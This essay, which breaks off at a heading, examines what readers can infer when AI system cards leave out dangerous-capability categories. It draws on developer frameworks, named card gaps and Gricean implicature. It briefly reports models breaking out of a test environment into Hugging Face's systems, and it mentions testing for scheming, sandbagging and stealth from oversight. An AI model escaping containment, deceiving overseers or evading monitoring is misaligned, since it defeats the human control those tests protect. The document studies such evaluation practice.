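# What Silence Implies When AI System Cards Omit a Dangerous-Capability Category

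## What a system card reports and how a category can be missing

A system card is the document an AI developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually when it releases the model. Some developers call it a model card or a safety report. Developers of the most capable models also use it to report whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer systems or cause some other severe harm. Occasionally a card doesn't mention one of these harms, even though readers had reason to expect it would, and developers release some models without a card.

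When a system card omits a dangerous-capability category, readers can't tell from the card alone whether the developer skipped the test, ran it and found nothing, or ran it and disliked the result. How to interpret the omission depends on what cards normally contain and who decides what belongs in them.

### Where system cards came from

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that anyone releasing a machine-learning model attach a model card, a short document describing the model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and other developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) have since published similar documents. The word "system" fits because people use a model together with the filters, monitors and access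 rules around it.

System cards have also grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 runs to more than two hundred pages. It describes how Anthropic trained the model and decided to release it, then gives results on coding, office work, refusals, honesty, misaligned behaviour and the model's possible welfare. The tests for dangerous capabilities come last and take up fewer than forty pages. Readers of such a document will not easily notice a missing category unless they already have a list of categories to check for.

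A dangerous-capability category is a type of severe harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, for which a developer tests its models. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. On that view, a good test measures how much closer the model brings a particular actor (a novice, a trained expert, a state) to a particular outcome, compared with the tools that actor already has, and a high score alone does not show this.

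### What the developer's framework leads readers to expect

Readers get their list of dangerous-capability categories from the developer's safety framework, the company's policy for identifying, measuring and containing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve of these policies and found that developers tend to use categories fixed in advance.

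OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable). OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to the harm, and evaluations must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People who have only older tools must be unable to cause the harm, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

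A threshold is the level of capability in a category at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two in each category, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches Critical when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention while connected to laboratory equipment.

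A designation is the developer's formal declaration that a model has reached a threshold, or that the developer will treat it as if it had. People make this decision, based only partly on test scores. At OpenAI, staff compile the results of automated evaluations into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which can ask for deeper tests before making a recommendation to the company's leadership. At Anthropic, under the policy in force for Opus 4.6, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided after a separate internal team criticised the evaluators' findings.

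Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had set for ruling out its threshold on automated AI research. The company therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research job at Anthropic. A model can thus score high without receiving a designation.

For major deployments, the framework also commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing, capability evaluations for each tracked category, and its reasons for deploying. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and states that the model has no plausible chance of reaching High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also takes a position on every tracked category for each of the three models it covers. Readers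 of these two cards will expect the next one to take a position on all three categories.

It is less clear how firmly they should expect them, because the promise covers "major deployments" and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases about whether a model falls under the framework at all. Other developers' policies are no tighter on the whole. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They often could not tell what a company had committed to because of phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". They graded only written commitments, so a company's conduct may be better or worse than its score. The list of categories also changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,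 reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework again, a month after its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Why a designation is costly

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, the company must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to outsiders. If the rating is Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

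OpenAI made its first Critical designation on 1 September 2026, for the cyber capability of a model called Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers at first, and it expected the new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Some of this would have happened without the designation, since OpenAI had also paused certain training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

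OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow releases. A developer can therefore have a commercial motive to leave a category untested or unreported.

### The kinds of gap

A gap is a category or result that is missing from a system card even though readers could expect to find it there. Any given card omits almost every subject, but most omissions are not gaps because readers don't expect the card to cover those subjects, such as forging banknotes.

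The largest gap occurs when a developer publishes no system card, which leaves the reader with no results and no indication of which tests the developer ran. A smaller gap occurs when a card omits a category, for example by covering biology and cyber but never mentioning autonomy. In a third case, the card names the category but gives no result, for example by listing autonomy among the areas the developer assessed and never returning to it. The reader then at least knows that the developer considered autonomy.

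Sometimes a developer relies on results from a related model. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) generally uses that model's results for GPT-5.5 Pro as well, which is the same model run with extra parallel computation as it answers. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risk. This seems reasonable for two settings of one model, but the inference weakens as the models become more different. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model has been found to be below High, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils from it (distilling means training a new model on an existing one's outputs) ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant rise in capability.

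A result can also appear in a document other than the model's own system card. Anthropic announced in the Opus 4.6 card that a separate report on sabotage risk would follow shortly after launch. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, so someone who searched only for a card under Terra's name could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had published nothing about it. Summaries can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes seven points, none of them about biological weapons, but it refers readers to the full card, which they would need to check before inferring anything from the missing topic.

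Last, the developer may redact a result. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. A reader can tell from a visible redaction that something was removed, but may not be able to tell from a summary.

Developers also edit cards after release, so a category that is missing on release day may be added within the month. OpenAI (2026) added a note on revised alignment evaluations to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, and an appendix on a new line of agents a week later.

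### What can lie behind a gap

Quite different facts can produce the same blank space:

- The developer did not test the category.
- It tested and found no cause for concern.
- It tested and found something worrying.
- It tested and could not tell.
- It has a result and withholds it, because publication would be hazardous or the information is classified.
- It has dropped the category from its framework.

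Readers easily forget that a test can be inconclusive, and such results may well be common. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic concedes that it is increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that a model has reached its thresholds. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts or tools might bring out more.

The public evidence on biology is mixed. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. A developer with both kinds of result for its own model could not honestly report either "clear" or "worrying".

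A developer could still report its uncertainty. In June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High threshold in biology, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing. It also disclosed that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, at a time when it had not yet determined whether Astra did.

Classified information and a change of framework explain two well-known absences from OpenAI's list. In April 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological capability from its tracked categories to its Research Categories, where it promises only to share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It argued that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It also removed persuasion, which in its view did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will handle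 persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. A reader who knows about the change would therefore treat a missing persuasion section as a gap in a card from 2024 but not in one from 2026.

Developers can also announce smaller omissions in advance. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI says it will leave two named evaluations out of future cards until it has fixed them. Both measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning.

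More than one explanation on the list can apply to the same omission. OpenAI still studies persuasion, so there may be findings, good or bad, on a category that a developer has dropped. A developer that withholds a result as hazardous may have found something alarming, but the details of a test can be unsafe to publish even when the model couldn't do the task.

### Four imaginary releases

Real releases differ in too many ways at once for a clean comparison, so this section uses hypothetical ones. Suppose a developer has a public framework with three categories: biology, cyber and autonomy (a model's ability to carry out long and consequential tasks without human direction). The developer releases a model in one of four ways.

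| Release | System card | Biology and cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Published | Results reported | Nothing |
| 3 | Same card as Release 2, plus one sentence | Results reported | Nothing specific; the added sentence reads "we assessed the model under our framework and judged it safe to release" |
| 4 | Same card as Release 2, plus one statement | Results reported | A statement that the developer did not test autonomy |

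Releases 2, 3 and 4 have identical text on biology and cyber, so any difference in what a reader believes about autonomy after reading them must come from the added words. The framework still lists autonomy, so the developer cannot have dropped the category. Releases 1 and 2 leave every other explanation open.

Release 4 contains an explicit negative statement, meaning the developer says outright that it did not test a category, found nothing, or is withholding a result. Its reader knows that there was no test, but not why or what a test would have found. Release 3 is harder to interpret, because a reader could fairly take "assessed under our framework" to include autonomy, which the framework lists, and the developer could reply that it meant only the tests it had reported.

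## Documented gaps in published cards

Most models from China's leading AI companies are released without published safety results. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported in October that the firm found a published safety result it could match to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine (1.1%) had such results at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

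SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave specific results for a named model. The results could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that the company had safety-trained or evaluated the model did not count. By subtraction, another 13 releases must have come with some safety information that did not meet this definition.

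A toxicity score alone was enough to qualify, so at most 31 releases had results on biological weapons or cyberattacks, and probably far fewer did. SemiAnalysis added that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks (the risk that people can no longer direct or stop a model). But the 857 releases came from nine companies, about 95 each, and many were presumably small models or minor updates. Few readers would expect a bioweapons test for those, so many of the 813 silences are probably not gaps in the sense used here.

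SemiAnalysis also warned that the companies could have run tests privately, so the lack of a published result doesn't show that nobody tested the model. A government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has tested some Chinese models. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium risk. But *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an article in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that the institute anonymises most of its results. They are therefore of little help to a reader who wants to know about a particular model.

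Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in 2025. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card. Google later published one, but until then outsiders had only the company's word that it had run any tests.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for US developers, so its count can't show by itself that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones.

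### Which categories developers report

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared eight developers from both countries. It recorded which of four categories each developer had covered for one of its leading models. Scheming, in the last column, means that a model deceives the people in charge of it to pursue some other goal.

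| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Automated AI research | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned without detail | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
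| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Fifteen of the 32 cells read "not mentioned", and twelve of those belong to the three Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a similar table from July 2025, already listed "None" for DeepSeek's R1 under biology and chemistry.

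The partial gaps at Meta and xAI are harder to interpret than the empty rows, because both companies published cards but left out specific information. Meta said it had evaluated whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons. It did not describe the scope, method or results of those evaluations, or classify the model under its safety framework.

xAI's omission of automated AI research seems to be a settled choice of categories. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published the following April, the company names the dual-use capabilities (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) that it assesses under its framework. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (usually shortened to CBRN), cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. AI research isn't on the list.

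A category listed as covered may also have been only partly tested. The institute noted that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biological risks and that the company ran no evaluations for chemical risk, internally or externally. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI explains that it also prioritizes biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and so it uses biological tests as the indicator for the whole category. This may be a sensible use of testing time, but it means that a designation for "biological and chemical" capability can be based on very little chemical testing.

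Google left two tests out of a suite that measures AI research skills because they raised security concerns about internet access. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also lacked details of how Google had tested for scheming, but Google's researchers had published those details in a separate paper.

Assessments of American cards from 2026 focus more on quality than coverage. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute praises OpenAI for comparatively broad risk assessment and strong external testing, and Anthropic for its evaluations of autonomous research and scheming. It also urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. For *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with the companies' frameworks. He argues that such documents now make a model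 publicly answerable, even though the evidence that matters most to the decision may stay inside the company. If he is right, a card that covers every category could still omit the most important evidence.

### What the most detailed reports leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked for that kind of omission in three of the fullest reports available in spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked the reporting on each chemical or biological benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) against STREAM, a checklist of what developers should report about such tests. Usually two of them scored the reporting on a benchmark independently before all three settled disagreements. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

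At least one report satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, partly or fully, but individual benchmarks met far fewer. The best-documented benchmark in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least in part, the best in the o3 report 11 of 20, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully explained how it drew out the model's best performance, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

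Some of these omissions changed what a reader would have concluded. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, so a reader could see that the scores had risen without knowing whether they were alarming. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had faced a harder format than the model, so that comparison flatters the model.)

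The o3 report disclosed which format of a virology test OpenAI used, but not that this format might be unable to separate o3 from its predecessor, o1. It required the model to pick one correct answer, and both models scored 59%, so o3 appeared no more capable than o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI had switched to the harder format by the GPT-5.4 card.

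Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may not have thought of some of the omitted items, or may have feared helping attackers, giving away commercial secrets, or letting test questions leak into the training data of later models. They don't claim that companies dropped embarrassing details, and their own explanations are also guesses, because they had no access to the companies' deliberations. STREAM was published later than all three reports, so the developers could not have used it as a checklist.

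The study covers only three reports and one kind of test, leaving out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. Their scores are a poor guide to a card published in late 2026. The Gemini example is still a useful warning, because Google published its results for the category and a reader could not tell from them that the model matched human experts.

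### GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version. The system card it published that day was for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two outside researchers objected that they could find no public safety tests of Pro, which they said was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic misuse, including biological research and cyberattacks.

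The researchers had found the problem by accident while testing other models, when they ran LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The mistake cost them $6,000, and the scores were noticeably higher than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% without tools, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 scored with them. They looked for OpenAI's safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro and found no card for that version either. Their best guess was that the strongest available model for dual-use biology had been on sale for at least two months without published safety tests.

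The critics objected to the precedent and to the false impression outsiders would get of how capable the best systems had become. They did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI runs filters that block dangerous requests.

The main defence is that Pro, like the later GPT-5.5 Pro, appears to be the same model run with extra parallel computation. OpenAI had openly taken this position before. When it released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 card because both used the same model. In the GPT-5 card, it called the base model's safety results "strong proxies" for the Pro setting and said it had therefore not rerun those evaluations. There is a good argument for this position. OpenAI's tests are supposed to establish what an attacker could do with the base model, including by building software around it. If the model is safe to release under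 those conditions, it should also be safe with OpenAI's own software around it.

The critics accepted part of this and corrected their article after learning that the practice went back to o3-pro. They kept their recommendations, which get some support from the GPT-5 card. OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested GPT-5's Pro setting separately, because parallel computation can raise scores and the model was already near the High threshold. The base model's results are therefore a weaker guide to the Pro setting when a small improvement could change the designation.

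A small improvement probably could not have changed GPT-5.4's designations, and a separate assessment of Pro would probably have left all three as they were. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, so a better score from Pro could have mattered only if it brought the system near Critical. In AI self-improvement, the model seems to have been well short of High. One of OpenAI's tests in that category uses 20 real problems that each took a team at the company more than a day to solve, and the best score by any model in the comparison was 8.33%.

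Even so, readers shouldn't have to work it out for themselves. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had earlier made this complaint about o3-pro, arguing that a system card is meant to cover more than the bare model and that if OpenAI skipped a full assessment because the results would be much the same, it should say so. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI explains far smaller omissions, such as running only 34 of the 40 challenges in one cybersecurity benchmark because of technical problems. It could easily have added a similar sentence about Pro.

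OpenAI's reliance on the base model's results is documented for o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, and the company later stated it as a general rule in the GPT-5.5 card. The same reasoning very likely explains the missing results for GPT-5.4 Pro, though this is an inference. The critics went further and said they would bet significant money that OpenAI had not tested Pro internally as thoroughly as the Thinking card describes for that model. They may be right, but they had no direct evidence. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", but that explanation cannot apply to GPT-5.4 Pro, which clearly is one.

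### Persuasion

OpenAI explained why it dropped persuasion from its cards when it revised its framework in April 2025, and later cards are consistent with that decision. The Future of Life Institute's entry for GPT-5 lists tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but none for persuasion. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI assesses the three tracked categories and adds an update on sandbagging, which it still studies as a research category. The card's closest ordinary safety test to persuasion is a set of simulated conversations about emotional reliance, which OpenAI uses to check whether the model's replies break its policies. These conversations don't measure how well the model can change somebody's mind.

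Other companies kept testing for persuasion. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had measured Grok 4's persuasiveness with MakeMeSay, a test developed by OpenAI in which one model tries to get another to say a secret word. xAI kept a section on harmful manipulation in its card for Grok 4.20. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about fifteen pages on harmful manipulation, compared with twelve on CBRN and seven on cybersecurity. A reader who has seen one of these documents will notice that persuasion is missing from an OpenAI card, even though it is no longer on OpenAI's own list.

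Evidence that models are persuasive has meanwhile grown stronger. In a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. It would therefore be a mistake to read OpenAI's silence as a sign that models are poor at persuasion.

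The preprint does not refute OpenAI's stated reason, that persuasion falls outside its definition of severe harm. A reader could accept every number in the preprint and still doubt that persuasion leads to harm on the scale OpenAI requires, by a path that evaluations can measure. Another could reply that a model that reliably sways voters or investors might do that much damage without anyone being able to trace it. A test score for GPT-5.4 would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the framework should cover.

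It would be conjecture to say that OpenAI dropped the category because it expected awkward results, or because a High designation would have delayed releases. Like any developer, OpenAI had a commercial interest in a shorter list, but that interest is not evidence of why it made this change. It is also unknown whether OpenAI has unpublished measurements of how persuasive its recent models are.

### Gemini 4 Argon

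Most of what a reader might find missing from the Gemini 4 Argon card is in another document. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model for Google on 30 September as a system for coding, office work and cyber defence. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, Google first gave it only to trusted cybersecurity defenders because of the model's hacking abilities, and planned to widen access in stages.

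On 13 October Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post about its approach to the model's safety. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its cards, gives the same date for Argon, but as the date of an update, so an earlier version of the card may have existed. If the card first appeared on 13 October, the early testers had the model for about two weeks without one.

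The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed both the 14-page card and the separate 217-page safety and security report. He found that the card contains the most important warning, that Google could not rule out various thresholds. It contains little more about red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour) than a statement that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which did not impress him.

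Google reports that, without safeguards, the model might be approaching the threshold at which it would significantly help people carry out high-impact cyberattacks, and the threshold at which the biological information it gives could contribute to severe harm. Google had similar doubts about stealth and situational awareness, meaning the model's ability to evade human oversight and recognise its circumstances. The report has chapters on all of these subjects, as well as on manipulation and the automation of AI research.

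Someone who read only the card could easily think Google had not addressed a subject that the report covers at length. The card is short because Google DeepMind describes its model cards as "simple, structured overviews" and had already published a separate frontier safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. Fortune reported that in 2025, after criticism of a thin card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Under that policy, a later model in the same family could have only a short card of its own.

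The long report also has gaps. Google tested its safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and CBRN, but the safeguards chapter has no corresponding section on manipulation. The most likely explanation, though only a guess from the report's layout, is that Google thought manipulation had not reached a level that called for such safeguards, since the executive summary does not list it among the thresholds in doubt.

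Zvi complained that Google described its safeguards vaguely, which he attributed to trade secrets, and that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Readers can check the changing comparisons against the report. Zvi attributed them to Google putting a favourable spin on the results, which is a judgment about motive. A shortage of matching results for the older models could produce the same pattern.

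Google also added assessments that earlier reports had lacked, covering how far it had automated its own AI research, the risk of losing control of its models, and the models' undesirable tendencies. It explained that rapidly advancing capabilities called for more transparency. Since Google presents these assessments as new, earlier reports probably omitted them because it had not yet done them in this form. If the report on its next frontier model omits them, readers will have more reason to ask why.

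## Whether leaving a category out says that no concern was found

Suppose someone reads the card for Release 2, the imaginary release whose developer reported on biology and cyber but left out autonomy. Knowing that the developer's framework covers autonomy, she concludes that the developer found nothing worrying there. She may have treated the omission itself as evidence. Or she may have thought the developer was implying that there was no concern, as a friend might imply that a medical appointment went well by talking only about the parking.

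The difference affects who is at fault if she turns out to be wrong. Misreading the evidence would be largely her own mistake, but if the developer conveyed that there was no concern, then it misled her, even if every sentence in the card is true. Philosophers of language have a detailed account of how people convey things they don't say, but it supports her reading less than she might hope.

### How people convey more than they say

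The philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), describes a conversational implicature as something a speaker communicates without saying it, which hearers work out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Under his Cooperative Principle, speakers should contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. More specific maxims cover truth, relevance, clarity and the amount of information. The first maxim of Quantity, that speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, matters most for omissions. Grice compares it to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two.

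In one of his best-known examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job and says only that the pupil's command of English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader can infer that the teacher isn't refusing to cooperate, since he bothered to write. The teacher also knows how good the pupil is at philosophy, having taught him, and knows that the reader wants to hear about it. He must therefore have something to convey that he is reluctant to write down, most obviously that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

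A speaker who says one thing implicates another if hearers can presume that he is cooperating, his words fit that presumption only if he believes the other thing, and he thinks hearers can see this. Grice adds that this counts as an implicature only if a hearer could replace her intuition with an argument based on the words, the maxims, the context and shared background knowledge.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradicting himself. The teacher could add that a colleague is writing separately about the pupil's philosophy. Context can also cancel it, for example if the employer had asked this teacher only about English and attendance. A developer could cancel any suggestion about autonomy by adding that it had not tested for autonomy, or that the results would follow in another report.

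Grice describes four ways of failing to follow a maxim, and a missing category could be an instance of any of them:

- **Opting out.** The speaker makes plain that he won't cooperate, for instance by saying that his lips are sealed. A developer does this when it visibly redacts a result.
- **A clash.** The speaker can't give the required information without going beyond his evidence. Grice imagines a traveller who asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The traveller should conclude that the speaker doesn't know the town. A developer with an inconclusive test is in a similar position.
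- **Flouting.** The speaker fails so blatantly that hearers look for a hidden message, as with the teacher's letter.
- **Quiet violation.** The speaker fails without drawing attention to it, and is then liable to mislead.

Many gaps in system cards look more like quiet violations than like flouting. The teacher's letter is only two lines long, so any reader would notice what it lacks. In a two-hundred-page card, a missing category may be obvious to a reader with the developer's framework at hand, but most others won't notice the omission and so won't look for a message in it.

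### Whether silence can carry an implicature

Grice's definition of implicature starts from a person who says something, or makes as if to say it, and his hearers work out what he implies starting from the conventional meaning of his words. A developer that never mentions autonomy gives readers no words on that subject to start from. Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem this is.

Wayne Davis, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, accepts that people often express things by leaving something unsaid. He says such cases don't fit Grice's definition of implicature, though they resemble it in many important ways. Tamburini (2023), in *Saying (nothing) and conversational implicatures*, prefers to change the theory so that a person can implicate something either by saying something else or by saying nothing.

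Klieber, in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, keeps Grice's three conditions but words them to include silence. In one of her examples, from the television series *Dear White People*, a student tells his strict father that he is thinking of going to Toronto for the weekend. The father looks at him and doesn't answer, and the student understands that he can't go. He could also argue for this conclusion, as Grice requires: his father heard him, would have said something superficially polite if he didn't much mind, and wants his son to notice that he hasn't.

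The father said nothing, whereas the developer of Release 2 published a long document. Klieber distinguishes literal silence, like the father's, from silence by omission, in which somebody speaks but leaves out a particular thing, and she warns that the two work differently. Much of the philosophical literature is about literal silence. Tanesini's *Eloquent Silences* (2017) sets aside "elephants in the room", the taboo topics that people avoid while talking freely about others. Linguists call silence about a topic "thematic silence". Kurzon's *Thematic silence as a speech act* gives the example of a politician who, in an interview, never mentions an embarrassing subject that has been in the news. The audience can tell what is missing because they already have the subject in mind. A category missing from a published card is a thematic silence, while Release 1, which has no card, is closer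 to a literal one.

For thematic silences, the dispute over Grice's wording matters less than it first appears, because the speaker has said something that could carry an implicature. Colonna Dahlman (2021) argues in *The non-saying of what should have been said* that when a speaker flouts a maxim, the hearer always relies on both what the speaker said and what the speaker should have said, by the standards normal in that context, but didn't. The teacher's letter, for example, would be a good reference for a job teaching English. If Colonna Dahlman is right, readers can't work out what an omission conveys from a card's text unless they also know what such cards normally contain.

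Eric Swanson's *Omissive Implicature* (2016) gives the fullest theory of such cases. According to Swanson, a person who doesn't say something can thereby implicate that he "didn't have sufficient reason, all things considered," to say it. This omissive implicature arises when the silence thwarts an expectation that is plain to both sides. If everybody is waiting for an apology and none comes, the silence conveys that the person saw insufficient reason to apologise. Silence conveys nothing when nobody expects the person to speak. Swanson mentions the mathematician Georg Cantor, whose failure to write about the reconstruction of the American South did not implicate that the subject lacked philosophical interest, because no one would have expected him to discuss it.

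By leaving out autonomy, a developer implicates that it lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to report on autonomy. Those considerations can be of any kind, including ignorance, embarrassment and a lawyer's advice. As Swanson says, omissive implicatures often leave many explanations open. A reader therefore needs further premises to conclude that the developer tested autonomy and found no concern.

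### The argument for "no concern" and its mirror image

The reader of Release 2 might reason like this:

1. Readers expect the card to cover autonomy, and the developer knows that they do.
2. The developer knows what its tests for autonomy showed.
3. If the tests had shown a concern, the developer would have reported it.
4. The developer reported no concern.
5. Therefore the tests showed none.

She still needs a step from Grice to turn this inference into an implicature. The developer could foresee that readers would reason this way and did nothing to stop them, so it was at least willing to let them believe the conclusion.

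A less trusting reader could accept that people expect the category and that the developer knows the result, yet conclude that the tests did not come out clean. This reader reasons that the developer would have reported a clean result, because it would reassure customers and regulators and publishing it would do the developer no harm. The reader of the teacher's letter reasons the same way, assuming that a teacher who thought well of his pupil's philosophy would have mentioned it.

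Both readers start from the same omission and use the same form of argument, but they can't both be right if the developer knows whether there was a concern. The Cooperative Principle does not favour either reader, since a cooperative developer would have reported the finding whether it was good or bad.

Davis thinks arguments in Grice's style are prone to this in general. When someone says "Some athletes smoke", hearers conclude that not all athletes do, supposedly because the speaker would otherwise have used the stronger word "all". But "several" is also stronger than "some", and nobody takes the sentence to deny that several athletes smoke. In Davis's view, the usual derivation looks convincing only because people already know what conclusion it should reach. Something similar may happen with system cards. Someone who trusts the developer will find the argument for "no concern" natural,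 someone who distrusts it will prefer the opposite argument, and each will think the conclusion came from the card.

### What can break the tie

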